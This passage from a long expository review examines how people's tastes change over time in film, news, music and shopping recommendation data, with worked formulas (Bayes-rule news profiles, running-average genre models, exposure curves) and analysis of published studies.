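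| Log | Ratings tested | Static RMSE | RMSE with forecast | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciao (shopping reviews) | 826 | 1.1099 | 1.0540 | 5.04% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 23,621 | 1.1287 | 1.1189 | 0.87% |
| Flixster (films) | 416,293 | 1.1189 | 1.1102 | 0.78% |
| MovieLens (films) | 353,575 | 0.8170 | 0.8150 | 0.24% |

The two film services show the smallest gains. The large gain on Ciao is based on only 826 ratings and deserves little confidence. The model has no separate term for how generously a user rates overall, so a user's list also changes when they start rating more harshly. Even so, forecasting changes in taste and generosity together improved film predictions by less than 1 per cent. This doesn't prove that tastes in films are stable, since a linear rule will miss sudden changes and may extend a trend that has already ended. Lo and colleagues found that the improvement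 came mostly from users whose lists kept moving in one direction. For many others, the forecast list was almost the same as the static one.

Koren's model, timeSVD++, remained a standard point of comparison for years. *Coupled Variational Recurrent Collaborative Filtering* (2019) still used it as a baseline for a new recurrent model, which divides the Netflix data into two-week steps. On the ten million MovieLens ratings, *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* found that a carefully tuned timeSVD++ reached an error of 0.7523 and beat all the more recent methods it was compared with. Much of the research has since moved to sequential recommenders, many of which use transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. These recommenders usually predict which item a person will choose next instead of how many stars it will get, so a change in how people use the rating scale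 affects them much less.

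## News reading: interests that follow events

A typical news article gets most of its readers within two days, while a film can find new viewers for decades. News readers rarely give star ratings, so researchers mostly work from clicks. An election or a football tournament can change a reader's clicks a lot from one month to the next, even if their underlying interest in politics or football stays the same. In 2010, three researchers at Google published a large study of such changes and a simple formula for separating a reader's lasting interests from the influence of current news.

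### A year of clicks on Google News

In *Personalized News Recommendation Based on Click Behavior*, Liu, Pedersen and Dolan (2010) examined the clicks of 16,848 users of Google News, a website that gathers articles from many publishers. Each user made at least ten clicks a month. The paper gives the period as 14 months, but its dates cover only 12. The researchers measured the L1 distance between each user's topic profile for June 2008 and their profile for each earlier month.

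The distance grew as the months compared were further apart. It was 31.9 per cent larger between July 2007 and June 2008, eleven months apart, than between May and June 2008. Chance alone would not explain this increase, but it is small for such a long period. If every reader's interests took a random step of about the same size each month, the distance after eleven months would be about √11, or 3.3, times the distance after one month, an increase of some 230 per cent. Most of the distance between neighbouring months must therefore come from things that do not accumulate, such as chance and passing events.

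The 31.9 per cent increase is hard to convert into a speed of change in taste because nobody knows how much of the one-month distance is due to chance. The reader in the first section, who makes ten clicks a month on two topics and likes both equally, has an expected distance of 0.35 from chance alone. For that distance to rise by 31.9 per cent, to 0.46, her true preference for one topic would have to rise from 50 to nearly 70 per cent. A modest increase in the measured distance can therefore reflect a large change in taste. Many of the Google News users probably clicked far more than ten times a month, which would make chance less important and the implied change smaller.

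Even the change that accumulates may not be a change in taste. Big stories often run for weeks, so June 2008 shared more of them with May 2008 than with July 2007. A reader who simply followed the main story of the day would also have a June profile closer to May's than to the previous July's.

Liu and colleagues also compared readers with the overall profile of their own country and with that of another country. On a scale from 0 to 2, the distance was 0.92 for their own country and 1.13 for the other. Even at 0.92, nearly half of a reader's clicks would have to move to other topics to match the national profile. The difference suggests that national news influences what people read, though readers in different countries also see different headlines.

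### Reading what the paper prints

The mix of topics a news site publishes can explain much of what a reader clicks on. In *We are what we click*, Makhortykh, de Vreese and colleagues (2020) obtained all clicks from June to August 2018 on the websites of two Dutch newspapers, the tabloid *AD* and the more serious *Trouw*. They sorted the readers into types by when and what they read. The types differed little in the mix of topics they read, which tended to follow what their newspaper published.

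Politics made up 20 per cent of the articles in *Trouw* and 8 per cent in *AD*, while sport made up 8 per cent in *Trouw* and 16 per cent in *AD*. Across all 14 topics, the L1 distance between the two newspapers' output is about 0.55. If a reader switched from one to the other and clicked on articles in proportion to what each published, her profile would change by that much without any change in taste. A loyal reader's profile could also change without any change in taste if her newspaper covered little but an election for a month.

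Makaroğlu, Cakir and Töreyin (2022), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Analysis of News Consumption in Turkish Media*, used monthly topic profiles like those of Liu and colleagues to study people who reached the newspaper *Hürriyet* through Twitter in 2019 and 2020. Individual profiles differed more between months than the profile of the whole audience did, but this would happen even if nobody's interests had changed. The data contain 5.7 million visits by 2.3 million visitors, or about two and a half visits per person in a year. Chance largely determines a profile based on so few visits, but it hardly affects the profile of the whole audience, which made more than 400,000 visits a month. The visitor identifiers also disappeared quickly, possibly because readers deleted them, which makes individuals even harder to follow.

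Some changes are personal. *Modeling Dynamic User Interests* (2021) mentions readers who discover a new subject on the internet. At the Japanese business newspaper *Nikkei*, *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service* (2018) identified groups of readers whose range of topics widened and others whose range narrowed. The few widening groups contained relatively young readers and more women, whereas the main readership consisted of men in their 40s to 60s. This suggests that people can change in different directions while the same events are in the news. However, the widening groups were especially drawn to politics and North Korea, subjects that can attract new readers simply because something has happened, so their wider reading may reflect events rather than a change in taste.

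### Which interests go together

The share of reading that goes to each topic can stay the same while the links between topics change. *Modeling the Dynamics of Online News Reading Interests* followed these links for ten months at a German news publisher. The links changed overall, but they also had stable periods lasting several months. The paper does not establish why they changed.

The same group later analysed 17 months of logs from a German publisher in *Recommending Personalized News in Short User Sessions* (Epure, Kille and colleagues, 2017). They modelled reading as a Markov process, in which the probability of the next category depends on the current one. The most frequent links between categories stayed the same throughout, but their probabilities changed. For example, using invented numbers, 30 per cent of people who finish a politics article might go on to economics in one month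 and 24 per cent in another, with economics the most common next step in both.

The two results are compatible if the pattern of links is fairly durable and only their strength varies. For a recommender, this variation is concept drift, because a rule such as "people who read about politics also want economics" becomes more or less reliable. But the links are averages across readers, so they can change when an event connects two subjects or when different people visit the site. They do not measure how fast any one reader's taste changes.

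Epure and colleagues also tested recommendations based on readers' interests over different periods. Combining short-term interests with long-term ones made the recommendations more accurate, while combining them with medium-term ones made the recommendations more varied. The gain in accuracy suggests that older clicks still contain useful information about a reader, even though the articles are out of date.

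### Dividing a reader's clicks by the news trend

Liu and colleagues wanted to know how much of a reader's clicking on a topic was due to the reader and how much to the news. If Nadia's share of clicks on sport rises from 10 to 30 per cent during the Olympics while everyone else's rises from 5 to 15 per cent, her profile changes, but she remains twice as interested in sport as other readers.

Their method is based on Bayes' rule, which relates two conditional probabilities:

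P(click | topic) = P(topic | click) · P(click) / P(topic)

The left-hand side is the probability that Nadia clicks on an article about a topic when she comes across one, which serves as the measure of her lasting interest in it. P(topic | click) is the share of her clicks that go to the topic. P(topic) is the share of news about the topic, which Liu and colleagues estimate from the public's share of clicks. They treat P(click), her general readiness to click, as constant, so it doesn't affect how her topics compare. Her topics can therefore be compared by dividing her share of clicks on each one by the public's share.

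They calculate this ratio for each past period and average the results, giving more weight to periods in which the reader clicked more. To predict what she will read now, they multiply the average by the topic's current share of public clicks. *News Recommender Systems*, a survey by Karimi, Jannach and Jugovac, reports that the current share is based on what all users read in the past hour, and that the method also takes the reader's location into account.

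A new reader's ratio could be extreme because of one or two clicks. Liu and colleagues therefore add ten virtual clicks at a ratio of 1, as if everyone had begun with ten clicks exactly in line with the public. The full formula is

score = g_0 · ( Σ_t N_t · (d_t / g_t) + 10 ) / ( Σ_t N_t + 10 )

where N_t is the number of clicks the reader made in period t, d_t is her share for the topic, g_t is the public's share, and g_0 is the public's share now. Suppose Nadia's record for science looks like this:

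| Month | Nadia's clicks | Her share for science | Public's share for science | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 30 | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| April | 10 | 20% | 20% | 1 |

If science now accounts for 10 per cent of public clicks, her score is

0.10 × (30 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10) / (30 + 10 + 10) = 0.10 × 110 / 50 = 0.22

The system calculates a score like this for every topic, then rescales the scores to add up to 1. If Nadia's scores added up to 1.10, her predicted share for science would be 0.22/1.10, or 20 per cent. A reader with no history gets a score of 0.10 for science, the same as the public's share.

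The formula assumes that an event multiplies everyone's reading on a topic by the same factor. This can't hold for very big stories. If science rose to half of all public clicks, Nadia's score would be 1.10, which is impossible because science can't make up more than 100% of her clicks. Rescaling brings the number back below 1, but her reading would probably move closer to the public's in such a month, because everyone would be reading about the same thing.

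The averaging also assumes that a user's lasting interests don't change. Nadia's ratio fell from 3 in March to 1 in April. She may have lost interest in science, or she may have had time for only ten articles and happened to choose two about science. The formula averages the two months in either case, because it removes the news trend but has no term for changes in her own interests. It also gives April less weight than March because she clicked less, even though April is more recent.

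### The live test

Google tested the method on about 10,000 users over 34 days. Some received recommendations from the existing collaborative filtering system, and others from that system combined with the new profiles. With the combination, clicks on recommended stories were 30.9 per cent higher and visits to the site 14.1 per cent higher. Total clicks per homepage visit hardly changed.

People with the new system evidently read more of the recommended stories and fewer of the others on the page. They also came back more often, so their total clicks must have risen by roughly 14 per cent. The increase in visits is probably the best sign that they found the new recommendations useful, because the extra clicks on recommended stories could simply have replaced clicks elsewhere on the page.

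The result is good evidence that the combined system chose stories better, but only indirect evidence about taste. The new part combined Nadia's past interests, the articles' topics and the current news trend, so the improvement could have come mostly from following the trend more quickly. Isolating the value of lasting interests would require another group whose recommendations used the same trend and topics but no personal history. Even a large gain from personal history would show only that interests last long enough to be useful, since a reader whose taste never changed would benefit at least as much as one whose taste changed slowly.

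### How soon an article loses its readers

Trilling, Dubèl and colleagues (2024), in *What is Popular Gets More Popular?*, analysed more than 12 million article views at five Dutch regional newspapers over 13 weeks in 2021. On average, views per hour peaked about two hours after publication and then fell quickly. The median shelf-life, which they defined as the time an article took to receive 90 per cent of its views in the data, was 34 hours.

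Articles on other news sites have similar lifetimes. Trilling and colleagues cite earlier research on Al Jazeera, where news articles received half of their views within 8 hours and 90 per cent within 40, while in-depth articles took 20 and 64 hours. On major British news sites, articles left the front page after 10 to 20 hours on average, depending on the site.

Part of this decline has little to do with lost interest, because an article that disappears from the front page will lose readers even if people would still like to read it. At the Dutch newspapers, the median shelf-life ranged from 14 to 72 hours, even though the newspapers shared many articles. Longer articles tended to last longer, as did those in the background and culture sections. The articles that were most popular in their first two hours tended to have shorter lives, which Trilling and colleagues tentatively attribute to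 breaking news running out of interested readers quickly. Articles that the newspapers posted on social media attracted clicks for longer.

The short lifetimes of news articles are a problem for collaborative filtering, which can't recommend an article until people have clicked on it. By the time it has enough clicks, the article may be old. A system that uses the content of articles can recommend one about a new telescope to someone who likes astronomy before anyone has read it. Karimi and colleagues found that 59 of 112 papers proposing news recommendation methods relied on the content of articles, while 19 relied on collaborative filtering alone, and the need for clicks helps to explain the difference.

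How fresh an article seems also depends on the reader. Yoneda, Koide and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms and System Architecture for Immediate Personalized News Recommendations*, describe a system for a Japanese news app that measures an article's age against the reader's last visit. An article from this morning is old for someone who opens the app every hour but new for someone who opens it once a day. Two people with identical tastes can therefore receive different recommendations because one checks the news more often. The system also updates a reader's profile after every click, and every ten minutes it recalculates how often groups of similar readers click on each article.

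### Stale articles on Google Discover

A system for Google Discover, a personalised feed of articles and other web pages in the Google Search app, handles the ageing of articles separately from personal taste. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an article can go stale. A newer article can supersede it, as when news of Queen Elizabeth II's death replaced reports that she was under medical supervision. It can also lose its value without any newer article, like a guide to tonight's meteor shower.

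To detect superseded articles, the system compares pairs of articles on the same subject. Google first used a large language model to classify about 1.1 million pairs, taking the majority vote of seven answers for each, then trained a smaller model on the results to do the same job with less computation. On 550 pairs labelled by people, the smaller model found 95 per cent of the cases in which the newer article made the older one stale. When it classified an article as stale, the classification was correct 83.5 per cent of the time.

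For articles that age by themselves, a second model uses the text, images and video to predict how soon readers will stop coming. It was trained on the share of past articles' first 30 days of visits that had arrived after 12 hours, one day, three days and so on up to 14 days. The threshold for removal is 90 per cent, so if the model predicts that an article will have received 92 per cent of its visits after three days, the system removes it once it is more than three days old. The training visits came from Google searches, because publishers' promotion of their own articles distorts ordinary page views.

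Over two years, user reports of stale content fell 54.9 per cent from their level before Google introduced the system. Reports about superseded articles fell 64.0 per cent, and reports about articles that had aged without being superseded fell 34.4 per cent. These figures imply that about seven in ten of the original reports concerned superseded articles.

The fall in reports was measured over two years, with no comparison group that went without the filters for the whole period. Google also improved the models and extended them to more regions during this time, and other changes to Discover may have contributed. Controlled tests provide stronger evidence for an effect. In one, people rated 11.2 per cent of the articles that the filters had made less visible as stale, compared with 4.3 per cent of those that had become more visible. When Google switched off both filters for some users for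 two months, the differences in behaviour were small. Users who kept the filters dismissed 0.16 per cent fewer articles and showed 0.26 per cent more positive engagement.

Neither filter uses information about the reader. An article that the system considers stale disappears for everyone, even people whose interests haven't changed for years. The fall of 54.9 per cent therefore reflects the ageing of articles and can't be used to estimate how quickly people's tastes change. Nadia may love astronomy as much as ever and still have no use for a guide to last week's meteor shower. Many of the remaining complaints are about articles that readers have already seen, on Discover or elsewhere. This kind of staleness does depend on the reader, but only on what she has already read.

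## Music listening: gradual change, repetition and life events

Fans may play a new song forty times in two months, whereas few people watch the same film even ten times. Music services therefore collect far more data on each person than film or news services do, and researchers can follow the same listeners for years. Repeated plays also make the logs harder to interpret, because the logs reflect both slow moves between genres and the much faster process of discovering a song and tiring of it.

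### A running average and a matrix of moves

Sanna Passino, Maystre and colleagues (2021) describe a model of gradual change in *Where To Next?*. Their Preference Transition Model predicts how a listener will divide the next quarter's plays among genres. It starts from the interest profile π_t, the share of plays that each genre received in quarter t, and combines the profiles of successive quarters into a running average:

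avg_t = (1 − γ) · avg_(t−1) + γ · π_t

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ = 1, the average reflects only the newest quarter, and when γ is near 0, new plays hardly change it.

The model then allows for typical moves between genres. A matrix A has one row and one column per genre, and the entry a_jk gives the fraction of a listener's weight on genre j that passes to genre k by the next quarter. Each row adds up to 1. The prediction is

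predicted π_(t+1) = avg_t · A

Suppose Nadia's running average was 50 per cent jazz and 50 per cent soul, and jazz made up 75 per cent of her plays this quarter. With γ = 0.36, her new average for jazz is 0.64 × 0.50 + 0.36 × 0.75 = 0.59, which leaves 0.41 for soul. If jazz keeps 90 per cent of its weight and 20 per cent of soul's weight moves to jazz, the model predicts a jazz share of 0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.2, or about 0.61.

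Fitting γ and the matrix together would take too much computation, so Sanna Passino and colleagues first find the γ for each listener at which the running average alone, with no moves between genres, best predicts the following quarter. They average these values over all listeners and then fit the matrix with γ fixed. The model predicts the total number of plays separately, so a listener who was busy for three months doesn't appear to have lost interest in every genre.

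Some of the largest moves between genres in the fitted matrix probably result from how the music is labelled. In one quarter, 87 per cent of the weight on "jamgrass" moves to "jam band", but only 0.14 per cent of the weight on "jam band" moves back. A fan of one jamgrass group will often play something with the broader label next, which is hardly a change in taste. Listeners also tend to stay with popular genres and leave rare ones.

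The matrix covers only one quarter ahead and is the same for every listener. In *Modeling Musical Genre Trajectories through Pathlet Learning*, Marey, Laclau and colleagues (2025) describe each listener's longer path through the genres as a combination of shorter, reusable paths. They also released 2,000 genre-tagged listening histories from the streaming service Deezer, each covering 17 months.

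### How much of the next quarter was predictable

Sanna Passino and colleagues fitted their model to the plays of 10,000 Spotify users in the United Kingdom, covering 4,430 genres over 18 quarters, from early 2016 to mid-2020. On average, listeners moved steadily further from their first-quarter profiles. This suggests that the change was not due to chance alone, although the available music and Spotify's recommendations also changed during that period.

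The model was trained on all but the last period and tested on the last one. The table gives the average total variation distance between predicted and actual profiles for Spotify and three smaller logs. The "order ignored" column gives the results for a factor model that uses each person's average over all past periods.

| Log | Users | Last period repeated | Order ignored | Preference Transition Model |
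|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify (quarters) | 10,000 | 0.389 | 0.509 | 0.378 |
| Last.fm (quarters) | 450 | 0.301 | 0.294 | 0.277 |
| MovieLens (years) | 1,320 | 0.618 | 0.637 | 0.601 |
| Yelp restaurants (years) | 1,808 | 0.584 | 0.542 | 0.549 |

On Spotify, the full model did only slightly better than repeating the last quarter's profile, reducing the distance by 0.011, or about 3 per cent. Most of what could be predicted was therefore persistence. There is no separate score for the running average, so the gain could have come from it, from the matrix of moves, or from both. On Yelp, the model that ignored the order of visits did best, so knowing which restaurants people had reviewed most recently helped little.

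Even so, a typical listener shifted nearly 40 per cent of their plays to other genres from one quarter to the next. Some of this shift must be due to chance, especially with 4,430 genres. The timing of the test may explain more of it, because the last quarter ran from April to June 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people's listening was unusual.

The model was clearly better at predicting which genres would gain or lose share than a rule based on the previous change, with an AUC of 0.698 compared with 0.581. Part of this advantage would exist even if nobody's taste changed, because a running average can show when a share is unusually high, and such shares tend to fall back.

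### Turning the weights into half-lives

A weight γ implies a half-life, the time it takes for a period's influence on the running average to fall by half. Each new period multiplies the influence of older ones by 1 − γ, so

half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − γ) periods

The weights below come from Sanna Passino and colleagues, and the half-lives are arithmetic from this formula.

| Log | γ | Period | Half-life (arithmetic) |
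|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | 0.360 | quarter | about 4.7 months |
| Last.fm | 0.803 | quarter | about 1.3 months |
| MovieLens | 0.495 | year | about 1.0 year |
| Yelp | 0.439 | year | about 1.2 years |

γ is the weight that predicts best, and its value depends on how noisy the profiles are as well as on how quickly people change. When a quarter contains few plays, its profile is unreliable and the model predicts better by relying more on older quarters. The values of γ therefore don't establish that musical taste halves in a few months and taste in films in a year.

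A simple case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a listener's true taste takes a random step every quarter, and each profile measures it with an independent error. After a long history, the best weight satisfies

γ² / (1 − γ) = variance of the steps / variance of the errors

For γ = 0.36, the ratio on the right is about 0.20. If the listener played four times as many songs, the variance of the errors would fall to a quarter, the ratio would rise to 0.81, and the best γ would be 0.58. The half-life would drop from 4.7 to 2.4 months even though taste was changing at the same speed.

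This may help explain the gap between Spotify and Last.fm, a site that collects people's listening histories from various players and services. It's hard to believe that Last.fm users' tastes in 2007 and 2008 changed more than three times as fast as Spotify users' tastes did a decade later. The Last.fm sample may consist of heavier listeners, and its music is sorted into 1,500 tags, compared with Spotify's 4,430 genres. Finer categories make the shares noisier but also reveal more movement, and these effects push γ in opposite directions.

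The length of the periods also limits what these figures can show. Last.fm's half-life of 1.3 months is shorter than the quarters from which it comes, so it means only that the newest quarter receives 80 per cent of the weight. Quarterly profiles cannot show how much a listener changed within six weeks. The MovieLens and Yelp figures come from yearly profiles, which would miss a change that lasted only a few months.

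Finally, each γ is an average over people, so it may not describe any one listener. If one listener's best weight is 0.10 and another's is 0.62, the average of 0.36 implies a half-life of 4.7 months, but their own half-lives are about 20 months and 2 months.

### Tiring of a song

A profile of songs changes much faster than a profile of genres. Suppose 30 of Nadia's 100 plays in March are of one new folk song. By April she has tired of it but likes folk as much as before, so she replaces those plays with 30 of another folk song and changes nothing else. The total variation distance between her song profiles for the two months is 0.30, but the distance between her genre profiles is zero.

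Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, measured how listening on Deezer changes with repeated exposure to a track. They followed 124 tracks from seven albums for two months after release and kept the 125,000 users who came across at least one of the tracks 40 times. They counted an exposure as a listen if the user played at least 30 seconds of the track. The share of exposures that became listens rose at first, peaked, and then slowly declined. Psychologists call this rise the mere exposure effect, in which people like something more as it becomes familiar.

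The researchers fitted the curve

P(listen) = Φ(0.7952 + 0.0048x − 0.0002x²)

where x is the number of the exposure and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The expression inside the brackets is largest at x = 0.0048 / (2 × 0.0002) = 12. Working through the formula gives a listening probability of about 79 per cent at the second exposure, just under 80 per cent at the twelfth and about 75 per cent at the fortieth. The fall is small, partly because the sample leaves out everyone who gave up on a track before forty exposures. Average listeners probably tire sooner than these fans did.

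The researchers found only a slow decline for 30 classic rock albums that were at least 25 years old. They chose albums that most users would already know, so users had little left to get used to. After the same number of plays, users can therefore be growing more interested in a new song but more bored with an old one.

Boredom also shows in the time between plays. Sguerra and colleagues summarise earlier work by Benson and colleagues, who found that the gaps between plays eventually lengthen. They also describe a model by Anderson and colleagues (2014) in which people are more likely to replay recently played items, but grow tired of an item after a while and eventually drop it. Anderson and colleagues later added the item's quality or popularity to the model, because people return more often to items that are good or well known.

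In a second Deezer study, *Ex2Vec* (2023), the same researchers used tracks released in August 2022 and required a user to play more than 80 per cent of a track. Interest again rose and then fell among users who came across a track at least 17 times, but it only fell among those with 5 to 16 exposures. In the groups with more exposures, the median gap between plays was stable for a while and then slowly grew.

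*Ex2Vec* also presents a model that keeps tiring of a song separate from a change in taste. The model gives every user and every song a fixed list of numbers, and the distance between the two lists, d_0, represents how unfamiliar the song is to that user. Every play temporarily reduces this distance:

d(t) = max( d_0 − λ · Σ_j (t − t_j + c)^(−a), 0 )

Here t_j is the time of an earlier play, λ controls how much each play counts, a controls how quickly its effect fades, and c is a small constant that prevents a very recent play from having an enormous effect. Sguerra and colleagues borrowed the idea from a model of human memory that usually sets a to 0.5. With that value, and leaving out c, a play from one day ago counts 1, one from four days ago 0.5 and one from 100 days ago 0.1. Interest is highest at a medium distance, where the song is familiar but not yet boring. The distance grows again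 after a long break, so a song that had become boring can regain its appeal.

The user's own list stays fixed throughout. Some earlier models moved it towards every song the user played, and so away from other songs. Sguerra and colleagues object that people can discover a new interest without giving up an old one, since someone can like both the Beatles and the Rolling Stones.

The Pandora internet radio service records some new interests more directly, because listeners create stations based on an artist, track, composer or genre. *Modeling Musical Taste Evolution with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Quadrana, Reznakova and colleagues, 2018) studied the stations of 330,170 listeners over one year, keeping only those created through the search box. Searching is a deliberate choice that owes less to Pandora's suggestions than clicking on a recommended station does, and replaying a song doesn't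 create new stations. The researchers trained a recurrent network on the first 11 months to predict the stations created in the twelfth. In tuning tests, the network's ten best guesses included only about 5 per cent of the stations that listeners went on to create. A listener's next new interest is much harder to predict than their genres next quarter, which are fairly easy to predict because tastes persist.

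### Moving listeners or moving songs

The distance between a listener and a genre can also grow because the genre's audience changes. *Taste Over Time* (Moore, Chen and colleagues, 2013) places Last.fm users and songs on a two-dimensional map, where users tend to play songs near their own position and near the song they just heard. The data contain roughly 200 million plays by 4,551 users from 2005 to 2012, divided into 32 quarters.

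They fitted the map in two ways, one with the songs fixed and each user taking a small random step every quarter, and the other with the users fixed and the songs moving. They also tried letting both move, but found the resulting paths hard to interpret. The log records which songs people played, so it can show whether a user and a song have moved closer together or further apart, but it gives little information about which of them moved.

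Changes in several paths in the second version coincide with outside events. Michael Jackson's songs barely moved until his death in June 2009, then moved quickly towards the centre of the map, where most users are. The Beatles' songs had been drifting slightly outwards and turned back in late 2010, when the band's albums first became available on iTunes. A model with fixed song positions would have to represent these shifts as changes in thousands of individual users or in the songs' general popularity.

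Moore and colleagues found signs that users move more than songs. Each version of the model penalises movement, and the best penalty was 0.01 for users and 2.0 for songs. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the model had about seven times as many plays for the average user as for the average song, and therefore more evidence for each user's path.

### Ageing, generations and who stays

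The longest Last.fm records let researchers look for changes over much of a lifetime. *Soundtracks of Our Lives* (Golubovikj, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2025) examines listening by age in the LFM-2b collection. It covers more than 40,000 users and over 542 million plays, according to the University of Gothenburg's *We get less favourite songs as we age*. *Unveiling the Listener Structure Underlying K-pop's Global Success* (2025), which also uses LFM-2b, reports that the collection contains about two billion plays by more than 120,000 users between February 2005 and March 2020.

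Teenagers in the study played a wide range of current popular music. Listening became more varied in early adulthood and then narrowed. Older listeners shared fewer favourites with people their own age. They kept playing new music but repeatedly returned to songs from their youth.

Three things could produce such a pattern. People may change as they get older. People born in different decades may always have had different tastes. Or listening may have changed for everybody between 2005 and 2020, as streaming replaced collections of discs and files. A person's age equals the current year minus their year of birth, so no statistical method can separate the three effects without a further assumption. Fifteen years of data also can't follow anyone from 15 to 65, so researchers have to piece together the course of a lifetime from people of different generations.

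Studies that compare age groups at one time are even more prone to this problem. In *Online Music Listening Culture of Kids and Adolescents* (2019), rock's share of listening is highest among 15- and 16-year-olds, at 20.4 per cent. The study compares different people, so it can't show that a particular child will come to like rock at 15 and lose interest at 17.

Moore and colleagues grouped users by their age in 2005 and followed each group as it grew older. The youngest group moved away from the most sugary pop towards dance music, R&B and hip hop. Older groups listened to different music from younger groups at the same age, which suggests a difference between generations or between periods. However, the users were far from representative of listeners in general, as about 57 per cent were from Brazil and 88 per cent were between 15 and 25 years old when the researchers collected the data.

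Older people's preference for older music may be a sign of stable taste. In *Environmental Changes and the Dynamics of Musical Identity* (2019), Way, Gil and colleagues found that Spotify users in the United States particularly like music released when they were between 10 and 20. A 60-year-old who plays songs from 1975 may therefore have liked them for decades. *Universality of preference behaviors in online music-listener bipartite networks* (2022) reports a similar pattern on a Chinese music service and describes preferences within a generation as much more stable. However, Spotify listeners of all ages mostly played recent music, and 28 per cent of all streams were of songs less than a year old.

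The age pattern could also come from people joining and leaving. Suppose a service has 100 users aged 20. Half of them give 80 per cent of their plays to little-known artists and the other half give 20 per cent, so the average is 50 per cent. Ten years later, 40 users from the first half remain but only 10 from the second. The average has risen to 68 per cent, though nobody's taste has changed. Sanna Passino and colleagues avoided this effect by following only users who stayed throughout, but their results apply only to such users.

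New users cause a similar problem, because every artist they play looks like a discovery. *Before They Were Cool* (2026), a study of whether early fans abandon artists who suddenly become popular, therefore counts a first play as a discovery only if the user already has at least six months of listening history. It uses MLHD+, a cleaned collection of 594,415 Last.fm histories. MLHD+ covers several times as many people as LFM-2b, but its histories end around 2013, before streaming became the usual way to listen.

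### Moving home and broken routines

If surroundings shape taste, people who move to a new place should gradually come to listen like their neighbours. Way and colleagues tested this with the records of 16.4 million Spotify users between December 2016 and February 2018. They grouped the 10,000 most-streamed artists into 200 genres and identified people whose usual location changed from one state to another during the summer of 2017. They paired each mover with someone of the same gender and age group who stayed in the mover's original state, giving 592,716 pairs.

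In samples of 1,000 pairs per state, movers' taste did not detectably shift away from that of the old state or toward that of the new one over the following months. Most differences between movers and the listeners they were paired with were within ordinary month-to-month variation. With samples this large, even a modest average effect should have been visible, so the result is good evidence that moving has little short-term effect on people's choice of genres.

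To study older moves, the researchers assumed that people who spent at least two of three Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays in another state had once lived there. Of these presumed movers, 64 per cent had tastes closer to those of the old state than to those of the new one. But compared with matched people who still lived in the old state, 57.5 per cent had tastes relatively closer to those of the new state, against an expected 50 per cent if moving had no effect. This difference is small, and some of it may predate the move. Country music fans, for example, may be more willing to take a job in Tennessee, and the holiday data contain no record of what people played before they left.

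The method could also miss some changes, because popular artists dominate every state's profile and moves within a state, such as from a small town in upstate New York to Manhattan, aren't counted. Way and colleagues add that streaming lets people take their music with them. Thirty years earlier, someone who moved would have depended more on local radio, and their tastes might have changed more.

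Kim, Askin and Evans (2023), in *Disrupted Routines Anticipate Musical Exploration*, reached a seemingly different conclusion from data on 44,794 Deezer users in nine countries. They represented each song by a list of numbers learned from the order in which people play songs, averaged these lists for each user and month, and measured how far each monthly average was from the same user's average over the previous six months. The further people travelled from their home city in a month, the more their listening differed from its usual pattern, and it also shifted towards the music of the places they visited.

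The lockdowns of 2020 tested the effect of a disruption that people had not chosen. South Africa imposed a strict national lockdown in late March, while Australia's restrictions were much milder. The distance between users' current and earlier listening rose by 0.023 more in South Africa than in Australia. For comparison, the distance between the average tastes of Australia and the United Kingdom is 0.08 on the same kind of scale. Across the countries studied, exploration rose in March and April and again after many of them reopened.

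The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measured different kinds of change. Kim and colleagues measured any departure from recent listening, including temporary ones such as playing samba during a two-week trip to Rio. Their measure also rises around the winter holidays, when people temporarily switch to Christmas songs. Way and colleagues asked whether people who moved adopted the typical genres of their new home and kept listening to them for months. A disrupted routine seems to change what people play at the time much more than it changes their lasting preferences.

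### Finding the moment of change

All these methods compare fixed periods, so they can blur a sudden change or place it in the wrong month. Eskandanian and Mobasher, in *Modeling the Dynamics of User Preferences for Sequence-Aware Recommendation* (2019), looked for the exact point at which the pattern of plays changes. They used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the listener is always in one of a few unobserved states. Each album's probability of being played depends on the state, and the listener may switch states between plays.

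The method learns these probabilities from all users' sequences, then finds the most likely series of states behind each user's plays. Suppose one state mostly produces metal albums and another mostly produces piano albums. If Nadia plays twenty metal albums followed by fifteen piano albums, the model will probably place the switch after the twentieth album. The method records a change point only if the joint probability of the new state and the album exceeds a threshold. The recommender can then use only the plays after the last change point.

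Eskandanian and Mobasher tested the method on sequences made by joining pieces of two randomly chosen Spotify playlists, so that they knew where each change occurred. The hidden Markov model found the joins more accurately than the standard methods they compared it with. But a join between two playlists is a much cleaner break than most people's listening contains, and it may resemble a change of activity more than a change of taste, as when someone switches from a running playlist to quiet dinner music and goes running again the next day.

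They also tested recommendations on the real histories of about 1,000 Last.fm users, which had no known change points. Dividing the histories at the detected change points raised the share of correct first recommendations from 24.7 to 28.3 per cent compared with the same kind of factor model without division. Over the first ten recommendations, the share rose only from 17.9 to 18.7 per cent, so recent plays evidently help most in predicting the next choice. Because the researchers set the threshold to make the recommendations as accurate as possible, the detected points mark places where discarding earlier plays improves prediction. Many could be changes of mood or occasion, after which the listener returns to the earlier music.

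## Shopping: short-lived intentions, seasons and lasting tastes

Buying a product often ends the interest that led to it, whereas people usually replay songs they enjoy. Someone who has just bought a washing machine, for example, won't need another for years. A customer's shopping log can therefore change completely from month to month even if their tastes stay the same.

What shoppers want changes on at least four time scales. The aim of a single visit lasts minutes or days. A product's buying cycle, the time until it runs out or wears out, may be a week for milk and a decade for a mattress. Seasons return every year, and the effects of a new child or a higher income can last many years.

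### One shopper's year

In January, Nadia needs running shoes. She makes 40 clicks at an online shop, 32 on running shoes and 8 on coffee, and buys a pair of shoes at the end of the month. In February she makes 20 clicks, 16 on books and 4 on coffee. The total variation distance between her click distributions for the two months is 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, but she likes running as much as before and stopped looking at shoes because she had bought a pair.

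If a shopper buys coffee every five weeks, a model that simply gives recent actions more weight would recommend coffee most strongly right after she buys it, when she needs it least, and less strongly as she runs out.

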